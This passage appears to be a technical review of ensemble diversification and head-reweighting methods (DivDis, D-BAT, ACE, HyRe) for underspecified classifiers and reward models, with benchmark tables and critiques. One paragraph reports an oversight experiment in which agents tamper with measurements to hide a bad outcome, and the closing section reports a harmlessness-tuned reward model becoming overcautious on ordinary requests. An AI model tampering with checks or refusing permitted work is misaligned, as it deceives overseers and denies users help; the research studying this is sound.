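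D-BAT provably works in a simple case. Two yes-or-no features always match in training, the first network uses one of them, and the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from training. If the second network minimizes the loss, it relies on the other feature. In experiments, D-BAT raised accuracy from 50.0% to 73.3% on MNIST-CIFAR and from 12.3% to 90.2% on the coloured digits.

Those gains came from unlabelled data that matched the test data. When the unlabelled MNIST-CIFAR images showed frogs, cats and other objects but no cars or trucks, accuracy was only 58.0%. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that badly chosen unlabelled data can create a new shortcut. If the unlabelled images are easy to distinguish from the training images, the second network can agree with the first on the training images and disagree on the unlabelled ones without learning anything about vehicles.

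### ACE and the mix rate

The penalties in DivDis and D-BAT suit unlabelled data with different *mix rates*. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the two rules disagree. Pairing digits and vehicles at random gives a mix rate of 0.5, while pairing every 0 with a truck and every 1 with a car would give a mix rate of 1.

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, developed a method that needs only a lower bound on the mix rate. ACE stands for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. With two heads and yes-or-no labels, each training step on the unlabelled data works as follows:

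1. For each input, compute the probability that the first head answers "yes" and the second "no", and the probability of the reverse.
2. Select the inputs with the highest probability for each of these two patterns. With a lower bound of 0.1 and 1,000 inputs, this means 50 for each pattern.
3. Treat the two answers in the pattern as correct labels and train the heads to give them with more confidence.

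The remaining unlabelled inputs add nothing to the loss. ACE thus enlarges small differences that already exist between the heads. Daniels and colleagues gradually raise the number of selected inputs from zero during training.

A calculation shows how the mix rate affects each method. Suppose one head has learned each rule perfectly and gives its answers a probability of 0.99. Suppose also that both labels are equally common and that disagreements run equally often in each direction. This pair of heads then receives the following penalties on the unlabelled data, where "ACE 0.1" means ACE with a lower bound of 0.1:

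| Mix rate | DivDis | D-BAT | ACE 0.1 | ACE 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 3.53 | 0.04 | 7.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.12 | 2.95 | 0.04 | 4.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The methods' penalties are on different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. At a mix rate of 0.1, the correct heads get a DivDis penalty of 0.33, while a pair of heads that disagrees on half of the inputs can get zero. Training therefore pulls the heads away from the correct rules. ACE 0.5 has a similar problem when the mix rate is below 0.5, because it has to select inputs where the correct rules agree and train the heads to disagree on them.

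Daniels and colleagues prove the general pattern for two rules. The correct pair reaches the lowest possible DivDis penalty only when the rules are statistically independent on the unlabelled data, which means a mix rate of 0.5 when both labels are equally common. For D-BAT, the mix rate must be 1. ACE only needs each kind of disagreement to occur at least as often as its lower bound.

These proofs don't rule out wrong pairs that score equally well. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training passes the same test trivially because it has no penalty. A low bound carries a similar risk, because ACE 0.1 requires disagreement on only a tenth of the inputs and many wrong pairs can disagree that often.

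The experiments fit this account. Daniels and colleagues ran the methods on six fully correlated datasets at five mix rates from 0.1 to 1. ACE 0.1 did best at a mix rate of 0.1 and lost accuracy as the rate rose. ACE 0.5 did best at mix rates of 0.5 and above and did poorly at lower ones. DivDis peaked at 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.

A developer with unlabelled data doesn't know the mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with several lower bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't sharply raise the loss on held-out data. This gave a strong signal on synthetic images and a moderate one on photographs. However, they chose the cut-off knowing the true mix rates and test results, so its reliability on a new dataset is unknown.

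### The Waterbirds comparison

Daniels and colleagues also compared the methods on the original Waterbirds data, where a few training birds appear on the "wrong" background. All figures are percentages, and the number after the ± sign shows the variation between runs.

| Method | Bird, average accuracy | Background, average accuracy | Bird, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 ± 2.3 |
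| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 ± 12.8 |
| Standard training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 ± 23.4 |

The gap of about 3 points in worst-group accuracy between ACE 0.5 and DivDis is well within the variation between runs. The difference is much clearer for the background, where ACE 0.5 gets 90.7% and DivDis gets 72.9%. This matters even though the task only asks about birds, because a rule that is a shortcut for one user may be what another user wants, so a method that reweights heads for many users needs each head to follow a single rule. Daniels and colleagues think that DivDis heads tend to learn mixtures of the two rules because its loss doesn't push decision boundaries into the sparse regions between clusters of examples.

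D-BAT is at a disadvantage on the birds data because the unlabelled set has a mix rate of about 0.5. It also depends on the first network learning a single rule that the second can disagree with. When Daniels and colleagues trained the first network directly on background labels, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%, and its worst-group accuracy rose to 50.3%.

Even so, the table may understate how well D-BAT can perform. Pagliardini and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of 88.7% on Waterbirds. Daniels and colleagues set the disagreement penalty's weight to 0.15, although they note that D-BAT's developers had found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective.

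In one experiment on oversight, a language model learns to predict from several measurements whether an outcome is good, for example whether a diamond is still in a vault. The measurements in the trusted training data are always accurate, so the data fit both "the outcome is good" and "every measurement looks good". In the untrusted data, some agents tamper with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. ACE separated real from faked successes better than DivDis did, and on the diamond task it came within one percentage point of the best method. That method learns from cases in which the measurements contradict one another. ACE doesn't use such cases, so it might still help against an agent whose tampering never produces them.

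### Unlabelled data and the pretrained model

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) is an independent study of DivDis and D-BAT. It assumes that someone always picks the best head, so its results measure only coverage.

They found the same dependence on the mix rate. On MNIST-CIFAR, moving away from a method's best mix rate lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, and neither adding heads nor retuning the penalty made up for the loss. The effect was much smaller on CelebA, where gender predicted hair colour in the training photographs. D-BAT scored 84.6% at a mix rate of 1 and 82.8% at 0.5, while a version of DivDis that trains one head at a time scored 84.8% and 86.1% at the same rates. At a mix rate of 0, where the unlabelled photographs never separate the two rules, both methods fell to between 73% and 75%.

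Pretraining mattered more. On Waterbirds, starting from a network trained on ImageNet instead of training from scratch raised the worst-group accuracy of the best DivDis head from 28.9% to 81.3%, and that of the best D-BAT head from 25.3% to 59.1%.

The heads trained from scratch had learned rules regular enough for other networks to learn, though not the difference between waterbirds and landbirds. Benoit and colleagues trained two new networks on the labels that a DivDis head assigned. The new networks agreed with each other on 91% of other images, compared with 55% when the labels outside the original training set were random.

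Using the second-best combination of network design and pretraining instead of the best one lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points. No combination was best on both datasets in this comparison, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which would do best. Extra heads did not help. With the second-best model for DivDis on Waterbirds-CC, worst-group accuracy was 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five.

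Benoit and colleagues prove that diversity cannot guarantee coverage by itself. Four test inputs are enough to illustrate the argument. Suppose the correct answer to all four is "yes" (Y), and seven heads answer as follows:

YNYN, YYNN, YNNY, NNNN, NYNY, NNYY, NYYN.

These heads are very diverse, since any two agree on at most two inputs, yet none gets more than two answers right. The same construction gives 2N − 1 such heads for any larger test set whose size N is a power of two. Diversification succeeds in practice because the network and its pretraining make some rules much easier to learn than others. If the desired rule is not among the easy ones, training the heads to disagree more will not produce it.

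### Random prior networks and the epinet

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all use unlabelled target data during training. A developer who trains one reward model for many future users has no such data, because each new user brings a new target distribution. HyRe needs only the ordinary training set. The fixed random component in each of its heads is a *prior network*, a small network whose parameters keep their random starting values. The output of head k is

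f_k(x) = g_k(x) + s × p_k(x),

where g_k is the part that training adjusts, p_k is the fixed prior network and s, the prior scale, sets how strongly the random part counts.

Suppose the only training example has input x = 1 and target output 0. Let one head have the prior p(x) = x and another p(x) = −x, let s be 1, and let g be a single adjustable constant in each head. Training sets the first constant to −1 and the second to 1, so the heads become x − 1 and 1 − x. Both give the correct output at x = 1, but at x = 3 the first gives 2 and the second −2, because training cancels the random priors only where there are data.

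Lee and colleagues use two designs, mainly because they add little overhead to a single network. A *shared-base ensemble* places many small heads and their priors on one common network. An *epinet* adds a small auxiliary network that takes an extra input called an index, a list of ten numbers in their experiments. Each value of the index yields a different prediction and so acts as a different head. In both designs, the trainable parts and the priors each have one hidden layer of 128 units, and training minimizes the sum of the heads' losses.

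That loss does not penalize agreement between the heads. If the trainable parts are flexible enough, they may cancel the priors on new inputs too, and the heads would then collapse to one function. Lee and colleagues rely on having observed that the heads of their large reward models stayed different. DivDis also looks for rules that disagree on the inputs the developer cares about, whereas random priors make the heads differ in arbitrary ways. For reward models, the priors take the pretrained model's final representation of an answer as input, so they vary features that the model already encodes. This may make useful differences more likely, but coverage again depends on pretraining.

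Two synthetic demonstrations show what such ensembles can represent. The first is a regression task with data from a Gaussian process, a standard way of generating random smooth curves. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks on seven points of a curve and compared their predictions at 1,000 inputs using principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in how a set of curves differ. Each of the top three patterns was smooth, affected mainly one stretch of the input range and preserved the fit to the training points. A few such patterns are easier to determine from a handful of labels than 1,000 unrelated predictions would be.

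The second demonstration simulates labellers who disagree. Each one labels points (x₁, x₂) in a square, with both coordinates between 0 and 1, and answers "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > 0. Each labeller has its own w₁ and w₂, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. The average of the heads approximated the labellers' consensus, while individual heads had sharper boundaries. With a larger prior scale, the boundaries became even sharper and the best head agreed more closely with a labeller whose answers were not used in training.

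It is less clear that the heads learned the labellers' rules from the data. For any point in the square, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is as likely to be positive as negative. With many labellers, the share of "yes" answers therefore approaches one half everywhere, and the pooled labels favour no particular line. The variety among the heads must come mostly from their random priors. This variety can still be useful, because a head that happens to resemble a new labeller will gain weight. But two numbers describe every labeller in this task, so 100 random heads have a good chance of including a near match. A near match is less likely for people's preferences about long answers, which vary in many more ways.

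### From planted to natural ambiguities

Most of these experiments plant two rules, and adding more makes the problem considerably harder. Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. With four heads, the best head for each rule scored as follows on test images in which the four pictures varied independently:

| Rule | Best of four DivDis heads | Upper bound |
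|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House numbers | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 66.1% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR photographs | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the heads barely learned the hardest rule, even though there were as many heads as rules. In a natural dataset, nobody knows how many rules there are, and a developer has no list of rules to check the heads against.

DivDis helped less with a natural shortcut than with most of the planted ones. Some chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the drain that doctors use to treat it, so a classifier can learn to detect drains instead of the collapsed lung. DivDis raised the detection score for untreated cases from 0.717 to 0.737, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its gains on the planted tasks were mostly tens of percentage points.

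Heads can satisfy a disagreement penalty by differing in ways that don't matter. Daniels and colleagues list this as a basic limitation of ACE, since a head may disagree by using an unrelated feature as long as it still fits the training labels. In a planted experiment, researchers can recognize such a head because it matches neither known rule. With natural data, they can mistake it for a real alternative, and five labels may not be enough to reveal the mistake.

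*Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) found that whether to encourage or suppress differences between ensemble members depended on how the human annotators disagreed, so more diversity is not always better. Planted tasks have one correct rule for the whole test set, but two users of a reward model may want opposite answers to the same prompt.

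## Benchmark tests of reweighted reward models

After testing on planted ambiguities, Lee and colleagues ran their main experiments on preference data. They started from three reward models trained by other developers. These were GRM-Gemma-2B and the newer GRM-Gemma2-2B, with two billion parameters each, and an eight-billion-parameter model from the AI company Skywork. The 2024 version of the paper covers only the two smaller models. Lee and colleagues attached 100 heads with fixed random priors to each model and trained it on UltraFeedback, a standard dataset for reward models, for 5,000 steps with 16 comparisons per step.

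GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, so at this stage the heads did not learn from many people with conflicting preferences, which is the situation that motivates the method. The differences between the heads must come mostly from their random priors, as in the simulation with conflicting labellers.

The test data come from four collections:

- **RewardBench** pairs prompts with a chosen and a rejected answer. According to *RewardBench* (2024), it covers chat, reasoning and safety and is meant to include queries unlike the training data. Lee and colleagues count 27 datasets in it.
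- **PERSONA** has 1,000 synthetic people with 200 preference pairs each. Lee and colleagues used ten of them.
- **Elix** has questions answered for five levels of education, from elementary school to expert. The pairs come from scoring how well GPT-4's answers suit each level.
- **Anthropic HH** has human choices, with one set about helpfulness and one about harmlessness.

The PERSONA labels record the preferences that a written profile implies, rather than choices made by a real person. For example, one of the ten personas is a one-year-old boy, who could not have compared two chatbot answers himself. Real users may be less consistent.

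### Scores on RewardBench

HyRe uses a few labelled pairs from each dataset to compute separate weights for that dataset. The table gives the overall scores that Lee and colleagues report, in per cent, with the unweighted mean of the four category scores (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning) in brackets.

| | GRM-Gemma-2B | GRM-Gemma2-2B | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.5 (84.5) | 88.4 (88.4) | 94.0 (93.2) |
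| 100 heads, equal weights | 84.5 (83.8) | 87.1 (86.7) | 94.0 (93.0) |
| HyRe, 1 label per dataset | 85.3 (84.5) | 86.5 (85.4) | 94.3 (93.4) |
| HyRe, 5 labels | 86.4 (85.9) | 88.5 (87.7) | 94.7 (93.8) |
| HyRe, 10 labels | 87.2 (86.3) | 89.7 (89.3) | 95.0 (94.2) |
| Best single head | 88.6 (88.4) | 91.8 (91.9) | 96.4 (95.9) |
| Best weighting | 90.0 (89.9) | 93.1 (93.3) | 97.2 (96.9) |

The bracketed figures matter because the reported overall scores don't all use the same average. For every static model in the comparison except Skywork 8B, the overall score equals the plain mean of the category scores. HyRe's overall scores are 0.4 to 1.1 points above that mean. Lee and colleagues (2025) say in their workshop abstract that five labels per dataset are enough to beat the best reward models of both sizes. With five labels, HyRe leads GRM-Gemma2-2B by 0.1 points on the reported scores but trails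 it by 0.7 on the plain mean. With ten labels, it leads all three original models on both measures, by 0.9 to 1.8 points on the plain mean.

Much of HyRe's improvement on GRM-Gemma2-2B reverses an earlier loss. Adding the heads and training them on UltraFeedback lowered the model's score by 1.3 points before any reweighting, and HyRe needed five labels to make up the difference. Reweighting with a single label lowered the score further, probably because it shifted weight towards heads that were no better on the rest of the dataset, which reduced the benefit of averaging.

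The gains are also uneven across categories. With ten labels, GRM-Gemma2-2B improved from 93.0 to 96.4 on Chat and from 91.2 to 93.5 on Reasoning, but fell from 77.2 to 74.7 on Chat Hard, which includes answers written to mislead a judge. GRM-Gemma-2B also lost 2.7 points on Chat Hard. The best weighting of GRM-Gemma2-2B's heads reaches 83.4 on Chat Hard, so better combinations exist, at least for those test items, but ten labels were not enough to find them.

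The scores for the best single head and the best weighting are upper bounds, because finding either requires the test labels. Reweighting with ten labels closes 31% to 49% of the gap between equal weights and the best weighting. The 2024 version listed 90.0 and 93.1 as the best single-head scores for the two small models. The revised version lists those as the best-weighting scores and gives lower scores for the best head, which leaves more room for mixtures to outperform any single hypothesis.

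### An advantage in labels

HyRe used ten labels from each of the 27 test datasets, 270 in total, and a separate set of weights for each dataset. The static models it was compared with were given no labels from the test datasets and applied one scoring function to all of them.

Reweighting helps a great deal on a benchmark whose datasets are uniform by design. One of RewardBench's safety datasets consists of requests that a model should refuse, and another consists of superficially similar requests that it should answer. A static model has to use each prompt to tell the two kinds apart. HyRe handles one dataset at a time, so a label that marks a refusal as the better answer strongly suggests that refusal is also better for the remaining items. A deployed reward model would have to score responses to both kinds of request from the same user, and weights that favour refusal would make it less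 accurate on the harmless ones.

The same caveat applies to the comparison with larger models. With ten labels per dataset, Skywork 8B scored 95.0, almost the same as INF-ORM, a static model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 95.1. With the plain mean, Skywork 8B scored 94.2. The result shows that a little information about the test can help as much as using a much larger model. It doesn't show that the reweighted model would evaluate answers better if both models had the same information.

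### The reported gain of 20%

The revised abstract claims a far larger effect, a 20% improvement in reward-model accuracy across 32 personalization tasks. It does not specify whether this is a gain of 20 percentage points or a 20% relative increase. The 2024 text instead plots averages for 18 target distributions from three collections and reports that HyRe surpassed the original 2B model with one to five labels. The 2025 workshop abstract gives no percentage.

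The 20% figure cannot come from RewardBench. A model that starts at 88.4 would pass 100 if it improved by 20 points or by 20%. Measured as a share of the remaining errors, the reported gains with ten labels are still below 20%, at 17%, 11% and 17% for the three models.

RewardBench probably supplies 15 of the 32 tasks. Lee and colleagues left datasets with fewer than 100 examples out of their averages, and the five Elix levels, ten personas and two Anthropic HH sets account for the other 17 tasks. If accuracy on the RewardBench tasks rose by 3 points, the other 17 would have to rise by 35 points on average to produce an overall gain of 20 points. A relative gain of 20% would require less, but most of it would still have to come from outside RewardBench. The figure is therefore best read as a claim about the personalization collections, and chiefly about synthetic preferences, rather than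 as HyRe's improvement over leading reward models on a general benchmark.

A large gain on such data is plausible because a few comparisons reveal that an answer is for a ten-year-old, and a reward model trained on general quality lacks that information. This does not show how much of the gain would carry over to people.

### Other rules for weighting the heads

Some of the improvement might come from any sensible way of combining 100 heads. The 2024 version compares HyRe with several other rules on the RewardBench datasets:

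| Rule | Labels per dataset | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0 | 59.0 |
| More weight to confident heads | 0 | 68.3 |
| More weight to heads with low entropy | 0 | 68.4 |
| Average of scores | 0 | 83.4 |
| Average of probabilities | 0 | 83.7 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 83.7 |
| Convex optimization of the weights | 40 | 84.5 |
| HyRe | 1 | 83.9 |
| HyRe | 5 | 85.7 |
| HyRe | 10 | 86.3 |
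| HyRe | 40 | 87.7 |

The two rules that rely on confidence do about 15 points worse than a plain average, so a head's confidence poorly predicts whether it is right on these datasets. This supports using 0–1 error rather than log loss.

Convex optimization is the only other method in the table that uses labels, so comparing it with HyRe is the fairest test. It searches for the weights that minimize the ensemble's error on the labelled examples. With 40 labels, it gained less than one point over a majority vote, while HyRe gained four. HyRe is much less prone to overfitting so few labels because its weights depend only on each head's own error count, whereas convex optimization chooses all 100 weights freely. The single model is a weak baseline, since it scored almost 30 points below the ready-made GRM-Gemma2-2B.

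### How many heads, and how many of them count

Lee and colleagues varied the size of the ensemble by drawing random subsets of the 100 trained heads, without retraining. These are average accuracies, in per cent, on ten RewardBench datasets:

| Heads | No labels | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | 20 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.9 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 | 92.2 | 92.1 |
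| 25 | 92.2 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| 50 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 93.3 | 93.4 |
| 100 | 92.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 93.4 | 93.7 |

Increasing the number of heads from 5 to 100 without any labels raises accuracy by 2.5 points, and reweighting the 100 heads with 20 labels adds another 1.3. A hundred equally weighted heads are more accurate than ten heads reweighted with 20 labels, so averaging contributes more than adaptation on these datasets. With only five heads, accuracy stops improving after about five labels, presumably because the best head already has most of the weight. Larger ensembles keep improving up to 20 labels, though the difference between 50 and 100 heads is within the reported uncertainty.

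To see how far the weights concentrate, Lee and colleagues computed an effective number of heads,

K_eff = exp(−Σ_k w_k ln w_k),

which is 100 when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single head has all the weight. After 20 labels it averaged 43, and the heaviest head had a weight of 0.10 on average. HyRe was thus still a broad mixture at that point, as the arithmetic of the update suggests for heads with similar error counts.

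The number was between 61 and 76 for choosing the correct program from a pair, and between 22 and 28 for LLMBar, a set of instruction-following tests that includes many misleading answers. Lee and colleagues explain that correctness is objective in programming, so the heads agree, while the adversarial sets need a small group of specialist heads.

The differences in accuracy between individual heads complicate this account. On the Java programs, the best head was 84 points more accurate than the worst, so the worst chose the correct program in at most 16% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. It had in effect learned to prefer faulty code. An effective number near 74 would fit an update that mostly removes such heads and leaves the rest with almost equal weights. If so, HyRe is screening out bad heads on these programs more than it is choosing between valid interpretations.

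On a dataset of offensive requests that a model should refuse, one head chose the refusal every time and another never did, a gap of 100 points. This is good evidence of coverage in one respect, since the heads include both a strict and a permissive rule. But the faulty-code heads show that random priors produce opposite rules whether or not anyone would want them.

Randomly chosen examples also worked, so a developer can personalize a model using whatever comparisons a user happens to make. Except in experiments that varied the number of labels, Lee and colleagues used 32 actively chosen labels by default, more than the one to five mentioned in the abstract. They also used benchmark results to help choose 0–1 error and a temperature of 1, so those defaults may suit the benchmarks slightly better than they would suit a new task.

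### Results outside preference data

HyRe does not depend on reward models, and tests on other tasks give a better idea of when reweighting helps. Lee and colleagues used three regression datasets from the UCI repository, a public archive of machine-learning data, on the energy efficiency of buildings, the motion of a robot arm and the output of a power plant. They sorted the examples in each dataset by the average of their input features and held out the top and bottom 5% as the shifted test set.

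| Root mean squared error, equal weights → HyRe | Energy | Robot arm | Power plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | 0.166 → 0.157 | 0.451 → 0.450 | 0.292 → 0.290 |
| Epinet | 0.140 → 0.135 | 0.482 → 0.481 | 0.307 → 0.304 |
| Shared-base ensemble | 0.151 → 0.143 | 0.532 → 0.531 | 0.298 → 0.296 |

Reweighting lowered the error in all nine cases, but by more than about 1% only on the energy data. The type of ensemble mattered more than reweighting. On the robot arm, separately trained networks had 15% lower error than the shared-base ensemble, the lower-compute design used for the reward models.

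WILDS is a collection of tasks with natural distribution shifts. In one, Camelyon17, a classifier looks for tumours in tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data. HyRe raised the accuracy of a shared-base ensemble from 71.5% to 75.2%. Results varied between runs by 3.4 points before reweighting and 5.3 after, so the 3.7-point gain may be due to chance. LISA, which uses labels identifying the hospital each training image came from, reached 77.1%.

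On four other WILDS tasks, reweighting had essentially no effect. The table uses each task's own metric, and its last column gives the best result among methods that train with such domain labels.

| Task | One standard model | Equal weights | HyRe | Best with domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 56.0 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 75.3 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 53.8 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 54.7 |
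| FMoW (satellite images) | 31.3 | 32.8 | 32.8 | 42.8 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 30.8 | 30.9 | 31.0 | 32.7 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that underspecification is much the same under some natural shifts as on the training distribution. If the heads disagree no more on the new inputs than on the old ones, labels cannot help choose between them. This fits the results on Amazon and, less closely, iWildCam, where even methods with more information gained little.

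This explanation is less convincing for CivilComments and FMoW. Other methods scored 17 and 10 points higher, so much better rules exist for the groups these tasks measure. A more likely explanation is poor coverage, with all 100 heads sharing the same weakness. The choice of measure may also contribute. CivilComments scores a classifier on its worst demographic group, while HyRe counts errors over whatever examples it receives, so it can favour a head that is good on average but poor on that group. Finding the best weighting with the test labels, as Lee and colleagues did for RewardBench, would help separate these explanations. If even that weighting scored about 58 on CivilComments, the problem would be in the heads.

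### The standing of RewardBench

RewardBench was the first widely used test of reward models, but it is now dated. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared reward models' benchmark scores with the quality of the chatbots trained with them. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse chatbots.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are questions that people had asked chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. In most categories a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. INF-ORM falls from 95.1 to 76.5, and an earlier release of the Skywork 8B model that Lee and colleagues used scores 73.1. The best model in the 2025 comparison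 scored 84.1.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models. Scores on the two benchmarks correlated more closely for these models than for other developers' models, which they took as a possible sign that those developers had tuned their models to the first version of the benchmark. This possibility weakens the comparison between HyRe and the leaderboard, where differences of a point or less decide the ranking. It matters less for the comparison between HyRe and equal weights, because both use the same heads on the same items and any tuning of the underlying model affects both.

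RewardBench 2 is also a better guide than its predecessor to some practical uses. Across 113 reward models, the average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with results in *best-of-N* selection, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one that the reward model ranks highest. The score was a much weaker predictor of results when the reward models were used to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. All reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 gave similarly good results there, and some high scorers did badly when they came from a different model family than the chatbot. HyRe is naturally suited to selection because its weights change with each user. However, the correlation holds across different reward models, and it is unknown whether it also holds across different weightings of one model.

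HyRe's published results use the original RewardBench. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still reports scores on both that version and RewardBench 2. For RewardBench 2, the study set aside 100 items from each of five categories to adapt its judges, then tested the judges on the remaining items. A similar split would suit HyRe, and a category with four candidate answers would leave more room for improvement than a test on which the model already scores 94%.

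High scores on general benchmarks are also weak evidence that a reward model can judge personal taste. *PersRM-R1* (2025) tested three reward models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, each with roughly seven to eight billion parameters, and found them poor at distinguishing between answers that suit different individuals. This suggests that the PERSONA and Elix results are more relevant to HyRe's purpose than the RewardBench results, even though PERSONA and Elix use synthetic labels.

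### Later uses and related methods

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the revised HyRe paper in 2026, and no independent replication appears to have followed. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) compares personalized reward models that learn from a user's past choices by prompting, summarizing those choices or adjusting parameters, but it does not include HyRe.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later borrowed part of HyRe's design in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*. Their reward model scores each step of a piece of reasoning by the chance that it will lead to a correct answer. They gave the model's heads fixed random priors to keep them from collapsing into one function, and they credit the idea to "Lee et al. (2026)", evidently the HyRe paper.

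HyRe computes one set of weights from a user's labels, whereas Qiao and colleagues train a small network to predict weights for each partial solution. The ideal weights used in training have HyRe's exponential form, but with log loss in place of 0–1 error. A second step shifts weight towards heads that give lower scores, because reward models tend to overestimate a weak reasoner's chances of success.

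On four image-reasoning benchmarks, choosing the best of 16 answers with this reward model gave an average accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for a standard reward model. Removing the learned weights lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 0.8 points, about the same as the variation between training runs. The system needs no labels at test time and is meant to select correct answers, so the results are better evidence for using random priors in reward models than for adapting to users.

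Other recent methods also weight a fixed or shared set of reward functions but obtain the set differently. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains its base functions on data from many identified users, choosing a starting point that a few updates can adapt to a new user. This addresses coverage directly but requires knowing who made each choice. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers a persona's weights over 29 ready-made rewards. A simulated judge for one persona preferred a model trained with the inferred weights to one trained with equal weights in 98% of decided comparisons.

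*CTTS* (2025) selects reward models for each question by their accuracy on the most similar questions in a labelled pool. Such a rule, applied to HyRe's heads, could favour strict heads for a person's dangerous requests and permissive heads for the same person's harmless ones. A single set of weights per user cannot vary between requests in this way.

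## Experimental comparisons with fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning can teach a model to refuse a person's dangerous requests and answer the same person's harmless ones, even if none of its heads already distinguishes between them. HyRe can only mix its existing heads, but it has far fewer values to estimate from a new user's labels. It sets 100 weights from 100 error counts, while full fine-tuning of a two-billion-parameter model can change all two billion parameters.

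This is a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias here is the error that would remain even with unlimited labels, because no weighting of the heads matches the user. Variance is the error from relying on a small sample of labels. Reweighting should therefore do better with few labels and fine-tuning with many, and the experiments give some idea of how many labels fine-tuning needs to overtake reweighting.

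### Tests with the same number of labels

Lee and colleagues compared HyRe with fine-tuning on a synthetic task whose inputs are lists of five numbers. In training, lists of numbers between 0 and 1 have the label 1, and lists of numbers between −1 and 0 have the label 0. The target inputs mix positive and negative numbers, and a random flat boundary separates the two labels. HyRe was more accurate with few labelled examples, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number of examples increased.

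The training inputs cover only 2 of the 32 possible sign combinations, so the training data do not determine the rule for 15/16 of the target inputs. The task also goes somewhat beyond underspecification, because the target rule can contradict the training labels. If the boundary can point in any direction, its five coefficients are all positive in only one draw in 32. In the other draws, the target rule contradicts some training labels, so a head that fits the training data perfectly cannot match it. This gives fine-tuning an advantage once it has enough labels.

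The second test used Camelyon17, the tumour-detection task, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 labelled images from the new hospital. HyRe beat fine-tuning with 4 and 8 images, but fine-tuning had overtaken it by 32. HyRe's reported accuracy of 75.2% on this task was presumably measured with the default of 32 labels, where fine-tuning does better. A hospital can easily label 32 images, so HyRe's lead with eight has little practical value. Doing well with few labels matters more for a chatbot, because few users would rank 32 pairs of answers before getting any benefit.

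DivDis reached 90.4% on the same task after training on 600,030 unlabelled images from outside the training hospitals. The two methods used different training set-ups, so their results are not directly comparable. The gap still suggests that unlabelled images can help more than a better way of using a few labels.

Lee, Yao and Finn found a much larger reduction in the labels needed when they compared DivDis with two methods that train on the target labels. The first adds the labelled target examples to the training set. The second, Deep Feature Reweighting, trains a network normally and then retrains its last layer on a small balanced set, so it changes trained parameters despite its name. On the fully correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either method had with 128.

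DivDis only had to choose between two heads already trained on unlabelled target images, which neither fine-tuning method used. The 32-fold saving therefore reflects both the unlabelled data and the advantage of selecting a head. It does not apply to HyRe, which trains without target data.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Side effects are clearest on the helpfulness and harmlessness sets of Anthropic HH. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on the training data for each set and compared the results with HyRe's. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a simple average added.

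| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.0 | 52.2 | 60.1 |
| 100 heads, equal weights | 66.3 | 50.9 | 58.6 |
| HyRe, adapted to helpfulness | 68.4 | 51.2 | 59.8 |
| HyRe, adapted to harmlessness | 64.2 | 57.7 | 61.0 |
| Fine-tuned on helpfulness | 73.0 | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Fine-tuned on harmlessness | 32.1 | 73.3 | 52.7 |

Fine-tuning does far better than HyRe on the goal it trains for. On harmlessness, HyRe closes only 30% of the gap between equal weights and the fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuned models do much worse than guessing on the other goal. The one trained for harmlessness ranks the less helpful answer higher in 68% of the helpfulness comparisons.

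A likely reason is that the harmlessness data are underspecified too. They contain few ordinary requests, so they fit the rule "always prefer the cautious answer" almost as well as "prefer the cautious answer when the request is dangerous". Fine-tuning then makes the model cautious even on questions that do not call for it.

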